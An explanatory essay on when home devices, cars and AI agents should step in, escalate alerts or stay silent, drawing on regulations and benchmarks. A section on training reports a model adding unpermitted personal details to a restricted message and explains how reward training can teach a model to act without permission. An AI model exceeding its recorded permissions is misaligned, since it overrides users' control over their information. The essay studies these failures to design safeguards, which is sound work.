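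These limits don't help much when a person cancels every alarm without understanding it, as someone with dementia might. A longer press wouldn't show whether she knew what she was cancelling, and a reset would only bring the alarm back for her to cancel again. Removing the button requires judging her capacity, which a stove can't do, so the decision has to involve another person.

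## Whom the device should alert, and when

The people a device calls for help usually didn't buy it, and they spend time on both false alarms and real ones. So the order in which the device tries its options matters to them as well as to its owner.

Suppose Maria extends her stove's permissions so that it may call for help. If a pan of oil overheats in an empty kitchen, the full *escalation sequence* might run like this:

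1. **Private signal.** Her watch buzzes, and nobody else notices.
2. **Stronger signal.** An alarm sounds through the flat.
3. **Veto window.** The alarm counts down for 30 seconds, and she can cancel it.
4. **Safe state.** The stove cuts the power.
5. **Chosen person.** Her neighbour gets a message.
6. **Emergency services.** The stove calls the fire brigade if there is smoke as well.

The early steps are easy to undo but rely on Maria, while the later ones work without her but take up other people's time and reveal details of her evening to them. A device needn't go through every step. UN Regulation 171 on assisted driving, as published by the European Union in 2024, lets a car's warnings start at any stage or skip one. If the oil is already burning, the stove should sound the alarm, cut the power and call the fire brigade all at once.

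The designer also has to decide how the device should treat an unclear answer. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) describes a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look at some roadworks. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready", which may mean that the driver understands the situation or only wants to cooperate. Feng argues that the plan for such an exchange should specify how long the car can wait and what it does if the answer is ambiguous or never comes. The paper is conceptual and tests no system, but a stove or watch needs the same kind of plan.

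### Warnings for tired and distracted drivers

The driver warnings that Europe requires do not go beyond the second step. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (European Commission, 2021) requires a car to warn a driver who reaches level 8 on a nine-level sleepiness scale, described as "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". The car judges this mainly from steering and lane position. The warning may intensify until the driver acknowledges it, and better driving counts as acknowledgement. Tired drivers therefore don't have to look for a button, but they are still tired even if a loud chime makes them steer well for a minute.

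A requirement for distraction warnings took effect on 7 July 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023). At 50 km/h or more, the car must normally warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds, for instance at a phone in their lap. From 20 km/h to just under 50 km/h, the limit in the regulation's annexes is six seconds.

These limits are generous. A car doing 110 km/h covers about 107 metres in 3.5 seconds. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. But a two-second limit would also set off warnings for many drivers who were only adjusting the heater, and the Commission requires makers to minimise false warnings.

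A car can also help distracted or impaired drivers without warning them about their state. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, gives points for this in its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026). To earn them, the car's collision warning or emergency braking must react at least 0.2 seconds earlier than usual for such a driver, which is about six metres at 110 km/h. Misjudging the driver's state then does little harm, because the car acts only when a collision is close.

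### Stopping the car when the driver doesn't respond

A warning won't help a driver who has fainted. Under Euro NCAP's protocol, a car may treat a driver as unresponsive if their eyes have been closed for six seconds, or if they don't look back at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning. To earn the points, the car must start an emergency function within five seconds of the start of a distinct warning. The car could therefore travel for about 11 seconds after the driver's eyes close, or some 340 metres at 110 km/h, before the function starts. The function keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from traffic ahead while slowing it to a stop or to below 10 km/h.

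UN Regulation 171 allows longer. It applies while the car is steering and controlling its own speed under the driver's supervision. If the driver looks away and never looks back, these are the latest times it permits:

| Seconds since the driver looked away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Tell the driver to look at the road |
| 8 | Repeat this more strongly, with sound or vibration |
| 13 | Tell the driver to take control immediately |
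| 18 | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop |

A car at 110 km/h covers 550 metres in that time, still steering itself. If this happens more than once in a drive, the car must turn off the assistance until the next start.

Other drivers need a warning too. In September 2026 a UN working party adopted a change requiring the hazard lights to come on when the stop begins, at least five seconds after the driver is warned. A final vote is due in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026). The five seconds would be a minimum, whereas Euro NCAP's five seconds is a maximum. If both are counted from the same warning, carmakers who want Euro NCAP's points will have almost no choice about how long the veto window lasts.

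### Why a safe state depends on the moment

A *safe state* is the condition a device falls back to when it is unsure or gets no answer, chosen to do the least harm. For a car, the safe state depends partly on whether it is already moving. NHTSA told Congress in February 2026 that keeping a drunk driver's car parked is probably effective if the car detects the problem before it has moved, but that stopping in a traffic lane once it is moving "may lead to significant unintended consequences". For example, a car stopped in the fast lane at night endangers its own driver and everyone approaching from behind.

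Euro NCAP accepts a car stopping in its original lane, a slower lane, the hard shoulder or an emergency area. But UN Regulation 171 requires cars that can propose or start their own lane changes to be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane on a highway, where this is possible and safe.

If the driver is unconscious, stopping is probably better than carrying on, even if the car has to stop in its original lane. The choice is harder if the driver is drunk but awake and still steering. Limiting his speed and letting him leave at the next exit may be less dangerous than stopping on the motorway, though he could hit someone on the way. The car therefore has to detect both its location and what is wrong with the driver, and cameras are poor at distinguishing drunkenness from tiredness.

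Switching off is safe for a stove at almost any moment, but not for heating in January or for an insulin pump over several hours. Control-IQ therefore returns to the pump's programmed rate instead of stopping insulin delivery.

### A child left in a parked car

When a parent leaves a child in a hot car, the child is in danger but the parent can cancel the alarm. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Occupant Monitoring Protocol* (2026) accounts for this. The car must detect the child directly, such as by breathing or heartbeat, and give a first warning within 15 seconds of someone locking it. If the child is still there, a stronger warning should start within 90 seconds of the end of the first. It must repeat at least once a minute for 20 minutes, through lights, sound, the car key or a phone app. Meanwhile, a dashboard message visible from outside must explain the noise to passersby.

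For extra points, the car must also intervene within ten minutes of being locked or five minutes of the first stronger warning, and immediately if the temperature becomes critical. The maker can choose whether the car runs the climate control, unlocks the doors, or contacts a rescue service or another carer. Climate control seems the best first step, because it works when nobody is nearby and a false alarm only drains some of the battery. Unlocking the doors lets anyone in, not only a rescuer.

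A parent can delay the first warning once, by up to ten minutes, but only with a deliberate action. Cancelling a warning doesn't postpone the intervention. Parents can turn the system off for one journey or for up to 30 days, after which the car prompts the driver to choose whether to leave it off. If the driver doesn't respond, the system turns back on. This default is sensible when the person at risk is a child aged six or younger who had no part in the decision.

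### False crash calls from ski slopes

The Apple Watch and newer iPhones can also call for help after a severe car crash. Apple says the watch shows an alert and can phone the emergency services after 30 seconds. Skiing has set off false alarms. A dispatcher quoted in Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023) said the device registers the chairlift ride as a car ride and the skier's sudden stop at the bottom as a collision.

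The dispatch centre in Summit County, Colorado, got 111 automatic crash notifications in November, 338 in December and 524 in January, according to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. Its two call-takers looked into every one. When they rang back, the owner often didn't answer, and ski patrollers had to go to the coordinates. Trina Dummer, the centre's interim director, said in December 2022 that she didn't think any of the calls had been a real emergency, SiliconANGLE (2022) reported. Riders on one Ohio roller coaster also set off 12 calls in three weeks, according to the University of Cincinnati's *WCPO* (2022).

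Horvitz's threshold for acting leaves these people out, because it counts only what the user gains and loses. If *D* is the harm that a mistaken call does to everyone else, the threshold becomes:

*t* = (*C* + *D*) / (*C* + *D* + *B*)

Suppose a real rescue benefits the skier by 500 units (*B*), while a mistaken call harms her by 1 (*C*) and harms dispatchers, patrollers and anyone kept waiting by a total of 20 (*D*). The phone should call if the chance of an emergency is above 0.2% when we count only the skier, or above 4% when we count everyone.

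Dummer was relying on memory rather than a proper count. But even if none of November's 111 calls was a real emergency, the true share of real ones could be as high as 2.7%, with 95% confidence. So a phone designed only for its owner could be right to keep calling from the slopes, while one designed for everyone should have stopped. Because the skier gets the protection and the county has to handle the false alarms, the maker has little reason to raise the threshold until the county complains.

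Steamboat Pilot's *Skiers and riders might be calling 911 without even knowing* reports that automatic 911 calls have saved people who couldn't phone for themselves, and that an Apple software update aimed to reduce false calls. Android Authority reports that ski resorts put up signs asking visitors to install the update or turn off automatic calling. But a skier who turns it off may forget to turn it on again for the icy drive home. Having it turn back on automatically when the phone leaves the resort would avoid this.

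### How long to wait before calling

A longer countdown gives people more time to cancel false alarms but delays help in real emergencies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 countdowns are for real emergencies and that people cancel half of the remaining false alarms every ten seconds. A ten-second countdown would then send 475 false alerts, while a 30-second countdown would send about 119 but delay the alerts for the 50 real emergencies by another 20 seconds.

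| Countdown | False calls | Real calls | Share of calls that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 30 seconds | 119 | 50 | 30% |
| 60 seconds | 15 | 50 | 77% |

Waiting 60 seconds instead of 30 before calling prevents 104 false calls and delays 50 real ones by half a minute each. The longer wait is worthwhile if the emergencies are mostly broken hips, but not if they are cardiac arrests.

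A longer countdown prevents accidental calls only if people notice it. A skier whose phone is zipped inside a padded jacket may never cancel the call, however long she gets. KSL's *Dispatchers get accidental 911 calls from skiers because of iPhone crash technology* describes such calls reaching dispatchers in Park City, Utah, when the countdown was 20 seconds. A louder alert, or a check that she is still moving normally, would probably help such skiers more than ten extra seconds.

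### Alerts to relatives of older people

At home, the device can often contact a neighbour or relative before calling an ambulance. Suppose a man of 84 lives alone with motion sensors in his kitchen and hall. He is usually up by eight, but by half past nine the sensors have detected no movement. He may have had a stroke, or he may have slept badly or gone to his sister's.

The system should first sound a chime in the bedroom, where the resident has a large button to press. If he doesn't press it within ten minutes, the system can message a neighbour who has a key. A mistaken visit takes the neighbour five minutes, so a fairly low chance of trouble justifies the message. She can also look through the door and judge what is wrong, which the motion sensor can't do.

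A single contact may be out. If each contact has an independent 60% chance of responding within ten minutes, the chance that at least one responds in that time is 84% with two contacts and 94% with three. But the device has to alert them all at once to achieve this, so three people learn that the user didn't get up, and each may assume that another has gone to check. Alerting them one at a time tells fewer people, but the third isn't alerted for 20 minutes. It is the better choice when the user is late getting up, while a detected fall with no movement afterwards warrants alerting everyone at once.

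If the sensors show a slow change, such as more trips to the bathroom at night, the system should tell him and let him choose whether his daughter or his doctor finds out. There is no emergency, and he is awake and able to decide what to do about it.

### When he doesn't want his daughter told

Suppose a man has said his daughter must never get an alert. The case for telling her anyway is that she may live closest and know his medical history, and she will have to look after him afterwards if he lies on the floor all night. He may be refusing out of pride, and in a real emergency he might be glad she came.

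But he is entitled to decide who knows about his health. He may fear, perhaps correctly, that one more fall will start an argument about a care home. If he learns that the watch alerts her whether or not he agrees, he can leave it in a drawer, where it can't call for help when he falls.

A man who refuses to have his watch alert one person may still accept help from others. If he falls and doesn't respond, the watch can call the neighbour or an ambulance, which protects him without overruling him. The emergency exception in European data law is no reason to alert the person he refused while another helper is available. If he no longer understands the risk, someone qualified should assess his capacity and, if necessary, change the list of contacts. Repeated cancelled alarms are a good reason to arrange that assessment, but they don't prove that he lacks capacity.

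### Telling the police or an insurer

If a car can refuse to start for a drunk driver, reporting the driver to the police adds no protection on that trip. There is a serious argument for reporting, since drunk drivers endanger other people and many passengers would phone the police about one, but it would also make errors much worse for the driver. If every wrongful block produced a report, American police could get some 227 million reports a year about sober people, even with 99.9% accuracy.

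The argument for alerting the police is stronger when the car is already moving and can't stop safely, because the police can then do something the car can't. Even so, a legislature should decide whether cars should alert the police and publish the level of evidence required, since the purpose is to protect the public. Drivers who expect their cars to report them also have a reason to cover the camera.

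An insurer can't help anybody in an emergency, so it doesn't belong in an escalation sequence. Careful drivers may want to share their data for a lower premium, and they can agree to that separately. The European rules on drowsiness and distraction warnings require a "closed-loop system" that continuously records and retains only the data it needs to work. Sending data on a driver's drowsiness to an insurer would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

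Rescuers need very little information. Euro NCAP rewards cars that include the number of occupants in the automatic emergency call after a crash. This number helps rescuers decide what to send and doesn't reveal how anyone was driving.

### Weak signs of self-harm

A watch might detect broken sleep, less movement and fewer trips out, and its software might infer that the wearer is at risk of harming himself. Staying silent seems heartless when he might die, and under the expected-benefit rule, even a small chance of preventing a death could justify a call.

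These signs reveal little about a person's risk. Suppose 1 in 1,000 wearers is at serious risk in a given week, and the software catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. Of 100,000 wearers, it would flag 80 who are at risk and 4,995 who aren't, so about 1.6% of its alerts would be right. If preventing a death is worth 1,000 times the harm of a needless police visit, sending the police is worthwhile only if it prevents a death in more than about 6% of the correct cases. That is a lot to expect, because most people at serious risk in a given week would survive it without a visit. These rates are invented and probably too optimistic, because devices measure mood poorly.

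A needless visit wastes time, and it may also frighten someone who was only grieving or bring in a relative who is part of the problem. People who hear of such visits may take off their watches when they feel low.

The device shouldn't contact anybody else on signals this weak. It can still always keep a crisis line easy to find for every wearer, without revealing a guess about any of them. A deliberate request for help is much stronger evidence, and the device should pass it on. Someone who has been through a crisis could also agree a plan with a friend and a clinician, under which the device messages the friend to ring if the wearer hasn't left home for three days. Everyone else should learn at setup that the device doesn't monitor for this, so that nobody relies on it.

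### What to settle beforehand

Most of these choices are easier to make at a kitchen table than during a countdown. Maria's permission record could gain these entries, which are again invented:

| Question | Maria's answer |
|---|---|
| Who gets an alert? | Her neighbour first, then her daughter, and never her insurer |
| When does the neighbour get one? | When nobody has answered an alarm for two minutes |
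| When do the emergency services? | Immediately if there is smoke, or if neither contact replies within five minutes |
| What does the message contain? | Her address and "stove alarm, no answer", with no history of earlier alarms |
| How does she cancel? | With the button on the stove, which also works after the messages have gone |
| What if there is no connection? | The power stays off and the alarm keeps sounding |

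The fifth entry would have helped in Colorado, where patrollers went out because skiers didn't answer their phones. A cancellation should reach everyone the device has alerted. If the device has called emergency services, the dispatcher should treat the cancellation as evidence but not close the case on that alone, since a confused or frightened person can press a button.

The last entry matters because a call can fail. Apple says the watch needs a mobile connection or Wi-Fi calling, and can fall back on a satellite link only where that service exists and a recent iPhone is nearby.

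Maria's contacts have to agree as well. Her neighbour may not want to be woken at 3 a.m., or may have moved away since Maria entered the number. A test message that the neighbour has to answer twice a year would reveal either problem before a fire.

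## Training models to judge when to step in

Maria's permission record lists what her stove may do, but the stove still needs software to decide when to do it. Newer systems use large AI models for this, like those behind chat assistants, because nobody can list every situation in advance.

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten such models judge when to step in, using 400 scenarios from the lives of 50 fictional people. Each scenario unfolds as four to six events in a person's email, calendar, chat, contacts and digital wallet, and nobody in it asks for help. The model sees the events up to some point, can look things up in a database and text files, and then takes one action or none. Every scenario includes a point where stepping in would be too early and another where it would be too late.

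Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses, 800 from each of ten models. When they rejected an intervention, they recorded whether it came too early or too late and whether it did too little or too much. The table shows five of the models and gives shares of all responses, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Stayed silent | Wrongly silent | Too early | Too strong | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
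| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30% | 7% | 11% | 7% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 7% | 11% | 8% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% | 0% | 24% | 16% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5% | 2% | 28% | 17% | 30% |

The best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave acceptable responses 72.88% of the time. Across all ten models, 61.20% of the rejected responses were too early, too strong or both. Qwen3.8 27B almost never stayed silent, so it never failed to step in when it should have, but annotators rejected nearly half of its responses.

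At the same 623 moments, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stepped in 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Pro gained 6 points from more acceptable interventions but lost 21 from fewer correct silences, so its overall score was 15 points lower. But silence alone isn't enough, since a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, stayed silent in 21% of cases and was acceptable in only 41.5%.

Averaged over the ten models, 58.88% of responses were acceptable in household scenarios, the highest figure for any of the ten areas of life in the test, and 53.25% were acceptable in health scenarios. The models carried out an action themselves in only 6% of health responses, compared with 20% of household responses. Their help came too late or did too little more often in health than in any other area, but most rejected health responses were still too early or too strong. Making a health device more cautious across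 the board would therefore reduce the most common error, but the device would probably help too late or too little more often.

Models did better when they checked the facts first. Annotators accepted 59% of reminders from models that had opened a relevant record or file, and 41% of the rest. Easier cases could explain part of that gap, but about nine percentage points remained when Pei and colleagues compared responses given at the same moment. For a stove, checking first might mean seeing whether the cook has set a timer.

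A model could read a restriction and still break it. In one family scenario, a stored permission allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8 27B sent only those words. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator rejected the message as excessive.

These percentages don't carry over directly to a kitchen. The models read emails, calendars and files, whereas a stove has to infer similar information from heat and movement. The test assessed each moment separately, so it couldn't measure how annoying a fifth reminder would be. The annotators had similar backgrounds, and only one judged each response, so nobody knows how often two of them would have agreed. The same annotator judged every model on a given scenario, which makes the comparison between models more trustworthy than the scores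 themselves.

### Judging from video and sound

A test with cameras and microphones gave worse results. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI services that process video and speech in real time, using recorded and computer-generated scenes from the kind of work robots do in shops, restaurants and reception areas. In some scenes a person was in danger, such as a child climbing a shelf while a caregiver faced the other way. In others, people were reading, chatting or walking past, and any speech from the service counted as an error.

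| Service | Spoke when someone was in danger | Spoke when nobody needed help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime | 49% | 66% |
| Qwen Omni | 31% | 50% |
| MOSS Live | 20% | 42% |
| Gemini Live | 17% | 24% |
| Doubao | 24% | 22% |

Four of the five services spoke more often in the harmless scenes than in the dangerous ones. The rates are rough because there were only 50 harmless scenes and 100 dangerous ones, all computer-generated. But a service that could usefully detect danger should have spoken clearly more often in the dangerous scenes, and none did.

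The services were much better at withdrawing when a person in the scene had declined an offer of help. Another AI model scored their replies for how politely they withdrew, and the average scores were between 2.53 and 2.66 out of 3. A refusal is easier to handle because the person has said what they want.

Feng and colleagues also asked each service, after the scene had ended, whether it should step in. In the harmless scenes, the answers averaged 2.16 to 2.74 out of 3, where 3 meant a clear statement that nobody needed help. The services could often recognise a harmless scene when asked, but an ambient agent has to judge without being asked. In the dangerous scenes, the answers averaged between 0.23 and 1.56 even when the services were asked, so they had trouble recognising danger as well as choosing when to speak.

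### Trap cases

A model that has only learned to react to certain sights can appear good at judging when to step in. A *trap case* tests for this by changing one detail of a situation that calls for help, so that the model should stay silent.

In *ProAct*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases in which a humanoid robot should step in and ten traps in which it should not. In one trap, a person stands up as if to leave but is only fetching water. In another, someone recounts a sad scene from a film, which a system that reacts to sad words would mistake for personal distress.

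The robot's software scores the moment from 1 to 5 on each of five possible reasons to act, including a change in the surroundings, a sign that the person wants something, and the person's emotional state. It acts if any score reaches 4, but intervenes in the conversation only at 5. When Zhang and colleagues replayed every case three times, 87.8% of its interventions were correct, and it intervened in 80% of the cases that needed it. GPT-5.1, a general model that received the same recordings and had to decide directly, scored 60% and 50% on the same two measures.

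Those rates imply that the robot's software wrongly stepped in on 10 of the 30 trap replays. GPT-5.1 did so on all 30 and also missed half of the real cases. Ten traps are too few for a precise estimate, but they still reveal an error that an ordinary test would miss, since a robot that stepped in every time would have been right in three-quarters of these 40 cases.

It is easy to write scenarios for a stove in which an alert seems right but isn't. If a pot is boiling and the kitchen has been empty for 15 minutes, the stove should sound an alert. But if the cook set a 20-minute timer before she left, she plainly means the pot to boil, and the stove should stay quiet even though the temperature and movement readings are identical.

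### Four ways to build the judgement

Tang and colleagues sort the methods for building such systems into four kinds, which makers can combine. The stove examples here are illustrations.

| Method | What a stove would do | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Cut the power at 250°C after five minutes without movement | A threshold that suits one kitchen may fail in another |
| Trained predictor | Estimate, from labelled examples, whether to step in | A yes-or-no label hides how much the help was worth |
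| Planning model | Simulate what would follow if it waited, asked or acted | The simulated cook may not behave like the real one |
| Reinforcement learning | Try many actions, often in simulation, and repeat those that earn the most reward | A badly chosen reward teaches the wrong behaviour |

Rules and predictors need little computing power, which matters in a watch, but they can't easily represent the value of waiting for better evidence. Planning models can explicitly compare waiting with acting. A model trained with reinforcement learning can also learn the value of waiting, as long as staying silent is one of the actions it can try.

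The smart-glasses system ProAgent combines a trained predictor with fixed rules. For training, Yang and colleagues used 60% of a public set of 300 everyday situations, in which people had labelled whether the wearer needed help and which tool would provide it. They had a large model write a description of each picture, then trained a small model to produce a similar description before deciding whether to help. Training it to describe the scene first raised the accuracy of its decisions by 3.6%.

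Two checks then decide whether a suggestion reaches the wearer. One compares successive camera frames to tell whether she is looking steadily at something or just walking past it. The other blocks suggestions that are too similar to a recent one. Without these checks, the glasses showed nearly twice as many reminders but the overall timing score barely changed, so accuracy scores can miss much of what makes a device irritating.

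For the main test, 20 volunteers recorded 92 hours of daily life in five cities and marked when they would have welcomed help. ProAgent timed its help up to 27.7% more accurately than competing systems, and its rate of unwanted help was up to 20.5% lower. After seeing the suggestions, 85% of the volunteers said they would use ProAgent.

Most of this help was about buses, prices and meals, and the average period in which it was welcome lasted 2.8 minutes. A device would have much less time to respond to a burning pan. The volunteers' average age was 24, so their reactions are a poor guide to how an 80-year-old would react. They disliked being asked whether they needed help and preferred to receive the information straight away, which might mislead the designer of a safety device. Skipping the question makes sense for a bus timetable, which people can ignore, but not for cutting off someone's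 stove.

### Why rewarding acceptance goes wrong

A maker with thousands of stoves in use could train its model on how people respond to them, rewarding it when someone accepts a suggestion and penalising it when someone refuses. Tang and colleagues warn that this favours moments when it is easy to accept and may overlook the people who would benefit most.

Suppose a stove offers to lower the heat in two situations. When the cook is standing at the stove, she usually accepts, but she could have turned the knob herself. When she is in another room, most offers interrupt her needlessly, but the rest save a pan or prevent a fire. The values in this table are invented, and making no offer is worth 0.

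| | Cook at the stove | Cook in another room |
|---|---|---|
| Offers accepted | 90% | 30% |
| Benefit of an accepted offer | 1 | 20 |
| Harm of a refused offer | 1 | 1 |
| Average reward, at +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Average real value | +0.8 | +5.3 |

A stove trained on whether people accept its help will keep offering it to cooks who are nearby and stop offering it to cooks who have left. But help is most useful when the cook has left. Once the stove stops offering help in those situations, it collects no more responses from them, so its data will never correct the mistake.

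The same arithmetic can instead train a model to make offers constantly. This happens if a refusal brings no penalty, because any offer might earn a reward and staying silent never does.

Physical devices have an advantage over most software because they can sometimes record what happens when they don't step in. If a stove gives no warning and a pan boils dry, the temperature sensor records it, and the maker can label the lack of a warning as a mistake. But if a watch does nothing while its wearer lies on the floor, it may record only that she took it off the next day. Field trials that randomize whether a device offers help can fill some of these gaps, as long as the randomization endangers nobody.

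### Teaching a model to stay silent

The most direct remedy is to have people label moments when a device should stay silent as well as moments when it should help. Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this for a phone assistant in *Perceive Before Reasoning*, and also split the assistant's job between two models. A small model, called a perceptor, decides whether to step in and narrows down the kinds of help that might suit the moment. A second model, about 90 times larger, runs only if the perceptor decides to step in, and uses the shorter list to work out what to suggest.

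The training data had too few cases where silence was correct, so Ding and colleagues repeated those until they were as common as the others. They also used a training penalty that concentrates on hard cases. If the gate gives the correct answer a probability *p*, the penalty is:

Penalty = −*α* × (1 − *p*)^*γ* × log *p*

Here *α* sets how much each kind of mistake counts, and *γ* sets how much training discounts cases the gate already gets right. With *γ* at 2 and equal values of *α*, a case at *p* = 0.3 counts about 560 times as much as one at *p* = 0.9. Without the middle term, it would count only about 11 times as much. A trap the gate keeps getting wrong would carry far more weight than an easy case.

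In the tests, the two-part system intervened in 7.21% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. An earlier assistant trained on the same data did so in 13.76% of them, and two general models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did so in 24% and 26%. The two-part system also chose the right help in 41.15% of all cases, compared with 20.82% for the earlier assistant.

Reinforcement learning rewarded the larger model for correctly staying silent and penalised it for mistaken interventions, even when the suggestion was well formed. Without this stage of training, the rate of wrong interventions more than doubled, from 7.21% to 15.56%.

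The assistant's caution also led it to stay silent when it should have helped. When it had to work from screenshots of the phone, this happened in 34.8% of all cases. It did much better with written descriptions of what the user had been doing. A device that relies on cameras is closer to the screenshot case, so a low rate of wrong interventions may partly mean that it is missing people who need help.

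Balanced training data also distorts a model's confidence. Suppose a maker trains a stove on equal numbers of moments that do and don't need help, but in Maria's kitchen only one check in 1,000 does. If *r* is that real share, then:

Real odds = reported odds × *r* / (1 − *r*)

When the stove outputs a 90% chance that Maria needs help, the odds are 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1/999 gives about 0.009, so the real chance is about 0.9%. If the maker forgets this correction, even a stove with a sensible threshold will repeatedly cut the power for no reason.

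The labels are uncertain. Some of ProAgent's false alarms came at moments its volunteers hadn't marked, but they might have found the help reasonable once they saw it. Yang and colleagues give the example of a reminder to get up after sitting for a long time. People reviewing a recording may also judge more calmly than they would while cooking.

Labeling with an AI model would be cheaper, but it isn't reliable yet. Pei and colleagues trained a small model on 7,600 of their annotators' verdicts and tested it on 400 others. Its output matched the human verdict 56% of the time, while calling every response acceptable would have matched about 55% of the verdicts in the full set.

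### Learning from overrides

When somebody cancels an action, the maker needs to know the reason before it uses the cancellation for training. The Porsche drivers' voice notes revealed four main causes, and each calls for a different change:

- **The device misread the situation.** The maker corrects the label and trains the model on the case again.
- **The person wanted something else.** The device stores this as that person's preference, without changing how it treats everyone.
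- **The device met a situation it wasn't built for.** The maker adds such cases to the training data or has the device hand over sooner.
- **The person pressed the button by accident.** The maker discards the case.

If a wearer tells ProAgent that she doesn't want bus times at a certain stop, it stores her remark with the place and what she was doing, and applies it only in similar circumstances. In tests, feedback of this kind cut unwanted help by 5.8%. A stove could collect a person's reason for rejecting help with two buttons, "wrong" and "not now", though many people will press the nearer one whatever their reason.

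A device should use preferences it learns from overrides only to intervene less. If someone cancels a stove's alarm whenever they sear a steak, the stove can reasonably wait longer before sounding it.

### Keeping permission outside the model

A maker could also train a model to respect permission by penalising it whenever it goes beyond the permissions on record. That helps, but a large enough expected benefit will outweigh the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 50 points and preventing a fire is worth 1,000. When a stove estimates a 10% chance of fire, the expected benefit of acting is 100 points, which is more than the penalty, so it learns to act without permission. Raising the penalty to 500 only raises the chance of fire at which it would act to 50%.

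Tang and colleagues therefore keep their permission test out of the reward. The model proposes an action, and a separate, ordinary program checks it against the permission record. If the record doesn't include the action, the program blocks it, however confident the model is. Ding and colleagues' small model can't replace this program because it is trained to estimate whether help is welcome, and its estimates can be wrong.

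The separate program has to check more than the type of action. If it had checked only whether the agent could send a message, it would have let through the one with the added name and location. Free text gives a model much more room to exceed its permission than a switch does, so Maria's record fixes the words, "stove alarm, no answer", and lets the model choose only whether to send them.

Penalties are still useful alongside the check. If the check blocks unpermitted proposals but training ignores them, nothing teaches the model to stop making them, and one mistake in the checking program would let them all through. A maker can penalise and count each blocked proposal. A rising count would show, before anybody is affected, that the model's judgement is drifting away from the permissions.

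### Three norms written as training examples

"Respect people's decisions" is too vague to train on. Many familiar rules for AI assistants also depend on a conversation. "Ask if you're unsure" works only if somebody replies, and "explain your concerns, then let the person decide" works only if the person is listening. Pei and colleagues had to tell their models explicitly that sending the user a message doesn't obtain her approval. A training example for a stove or a car has to specify what the device does if nobody answers.

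Each norm below comes with a case and a trap, in which one detail changes. All of them are invented.

| Norm | Case and correct response | Changed detail and correct response |
|---|---|---|
| **Consent:** act only within the current record, however useful another action looks | A pan is at 260°C and the kitchen has been empty for six minutes. The stove sounds its 30-second alarm, then cuts the power. | An update last night added a camera, so Maria's permission has lapsed. The stove sounds the alarm and asks her to renew it, but leaves the power on. |
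| **Override:** a cancellation stops what the person cancelled and nothing else | A driver cancels cruise control on a clear road. The car hands back control of the speed and doesn't offer cruise control again. | A lorry has stopped ahead. The car still hands back the speed, but emergency braking stays on and acts if she doesn't brake. |
| **Escalation:** contact the next person only if nobody has answered | The stove's alarm has sounded for two minutes without an answer. The stove sends the neighbour the agreed message. | Someone pressed the cancel button after 110 seconds. The stove contacts nobody and records the cancellation. |

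A complete example would also contain the sensor readings, the permission record, and some wrong responses with the reason each is wrong. The four kinds of fault in Pei and colleagues' test work well for the wrong responses. In the escalation case, messaging the neighbour after 30 seconds is too early, and after ten minutes is too late. Only sounding the alarm again is too weak. Adding "third alarm this week" to the message is too strong, because the neighbour doesn't need Maria's history to knock on her door.

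Developers can turn one case into many by changing one fact at a time. The pan can be hot or cool, the kitchen empty or occupied, the permission current or lapsed, the alarm answered or ignored, and the connection working or broken. Those five facts give 32 combinations, and in most of them the stove should do less than in the first case. This method takes little effort and supplies examples of the device staying silent, which ordinary data lacks.

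Writing the examples also forces a maker to choose between views of when a device should step in. A hot pan in an empty kitchen is just as dangerous after Maria's permission has lapsed, so someone who weighs expected benefit against harm would label cutting the power as correct. Someone who thinks a device should protect people even without their agreement would do the same. Only a supporter of advance permission would accept the label in the table, and someone who thinks devices shouldn't act on welfare at all wouldn't build this stove.

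If annotators who disagree about this each label part of the data, the model will learn a mixture of their views that none of them holds. It might respect a lapsed permission when the pan is at 240°C and ignore it at 260°C, and nobody will have written down a rule for the difference or be able to explain it to Maria. The maker should settle the question first, give all its annotators the same answer, and tell buyers what it is.

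## Checking devices before and after sale

If a maker promises that its stove will never act on a lapsed permission, outsiders can check that claim by testing the stove before it goes on sale and later examining records of what it did in people's kitchens. They need to do both because a laboratory can simulate a forgotten pan but not a year of ordinary cooking. Software can also behave differently when it detects a test. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars that fully controlled their pollution only during official emissions tests.

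### Tests with a stated pass mark

The permission check is the easiest part to test, because it is an ordinary program with a limited number of inputs. A tester can run every combination of inputs, such as a hot or cool pan and current or lapsed permission, and fail the stove if it ever does something the permission record doesn't allow.

A model's judgement has too many possible inputs for that, so the tester has to use a sample. If the stove fails a share *f* of the time, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *n* × *f* is 3. After *n* clean trials, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that:

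Failure rate < 3 / *n*

If testers staged 300 forgotten pans and the stove sounded an alarm for every one, that would show that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 forgotten pans, at least among those similar to the ones staged.

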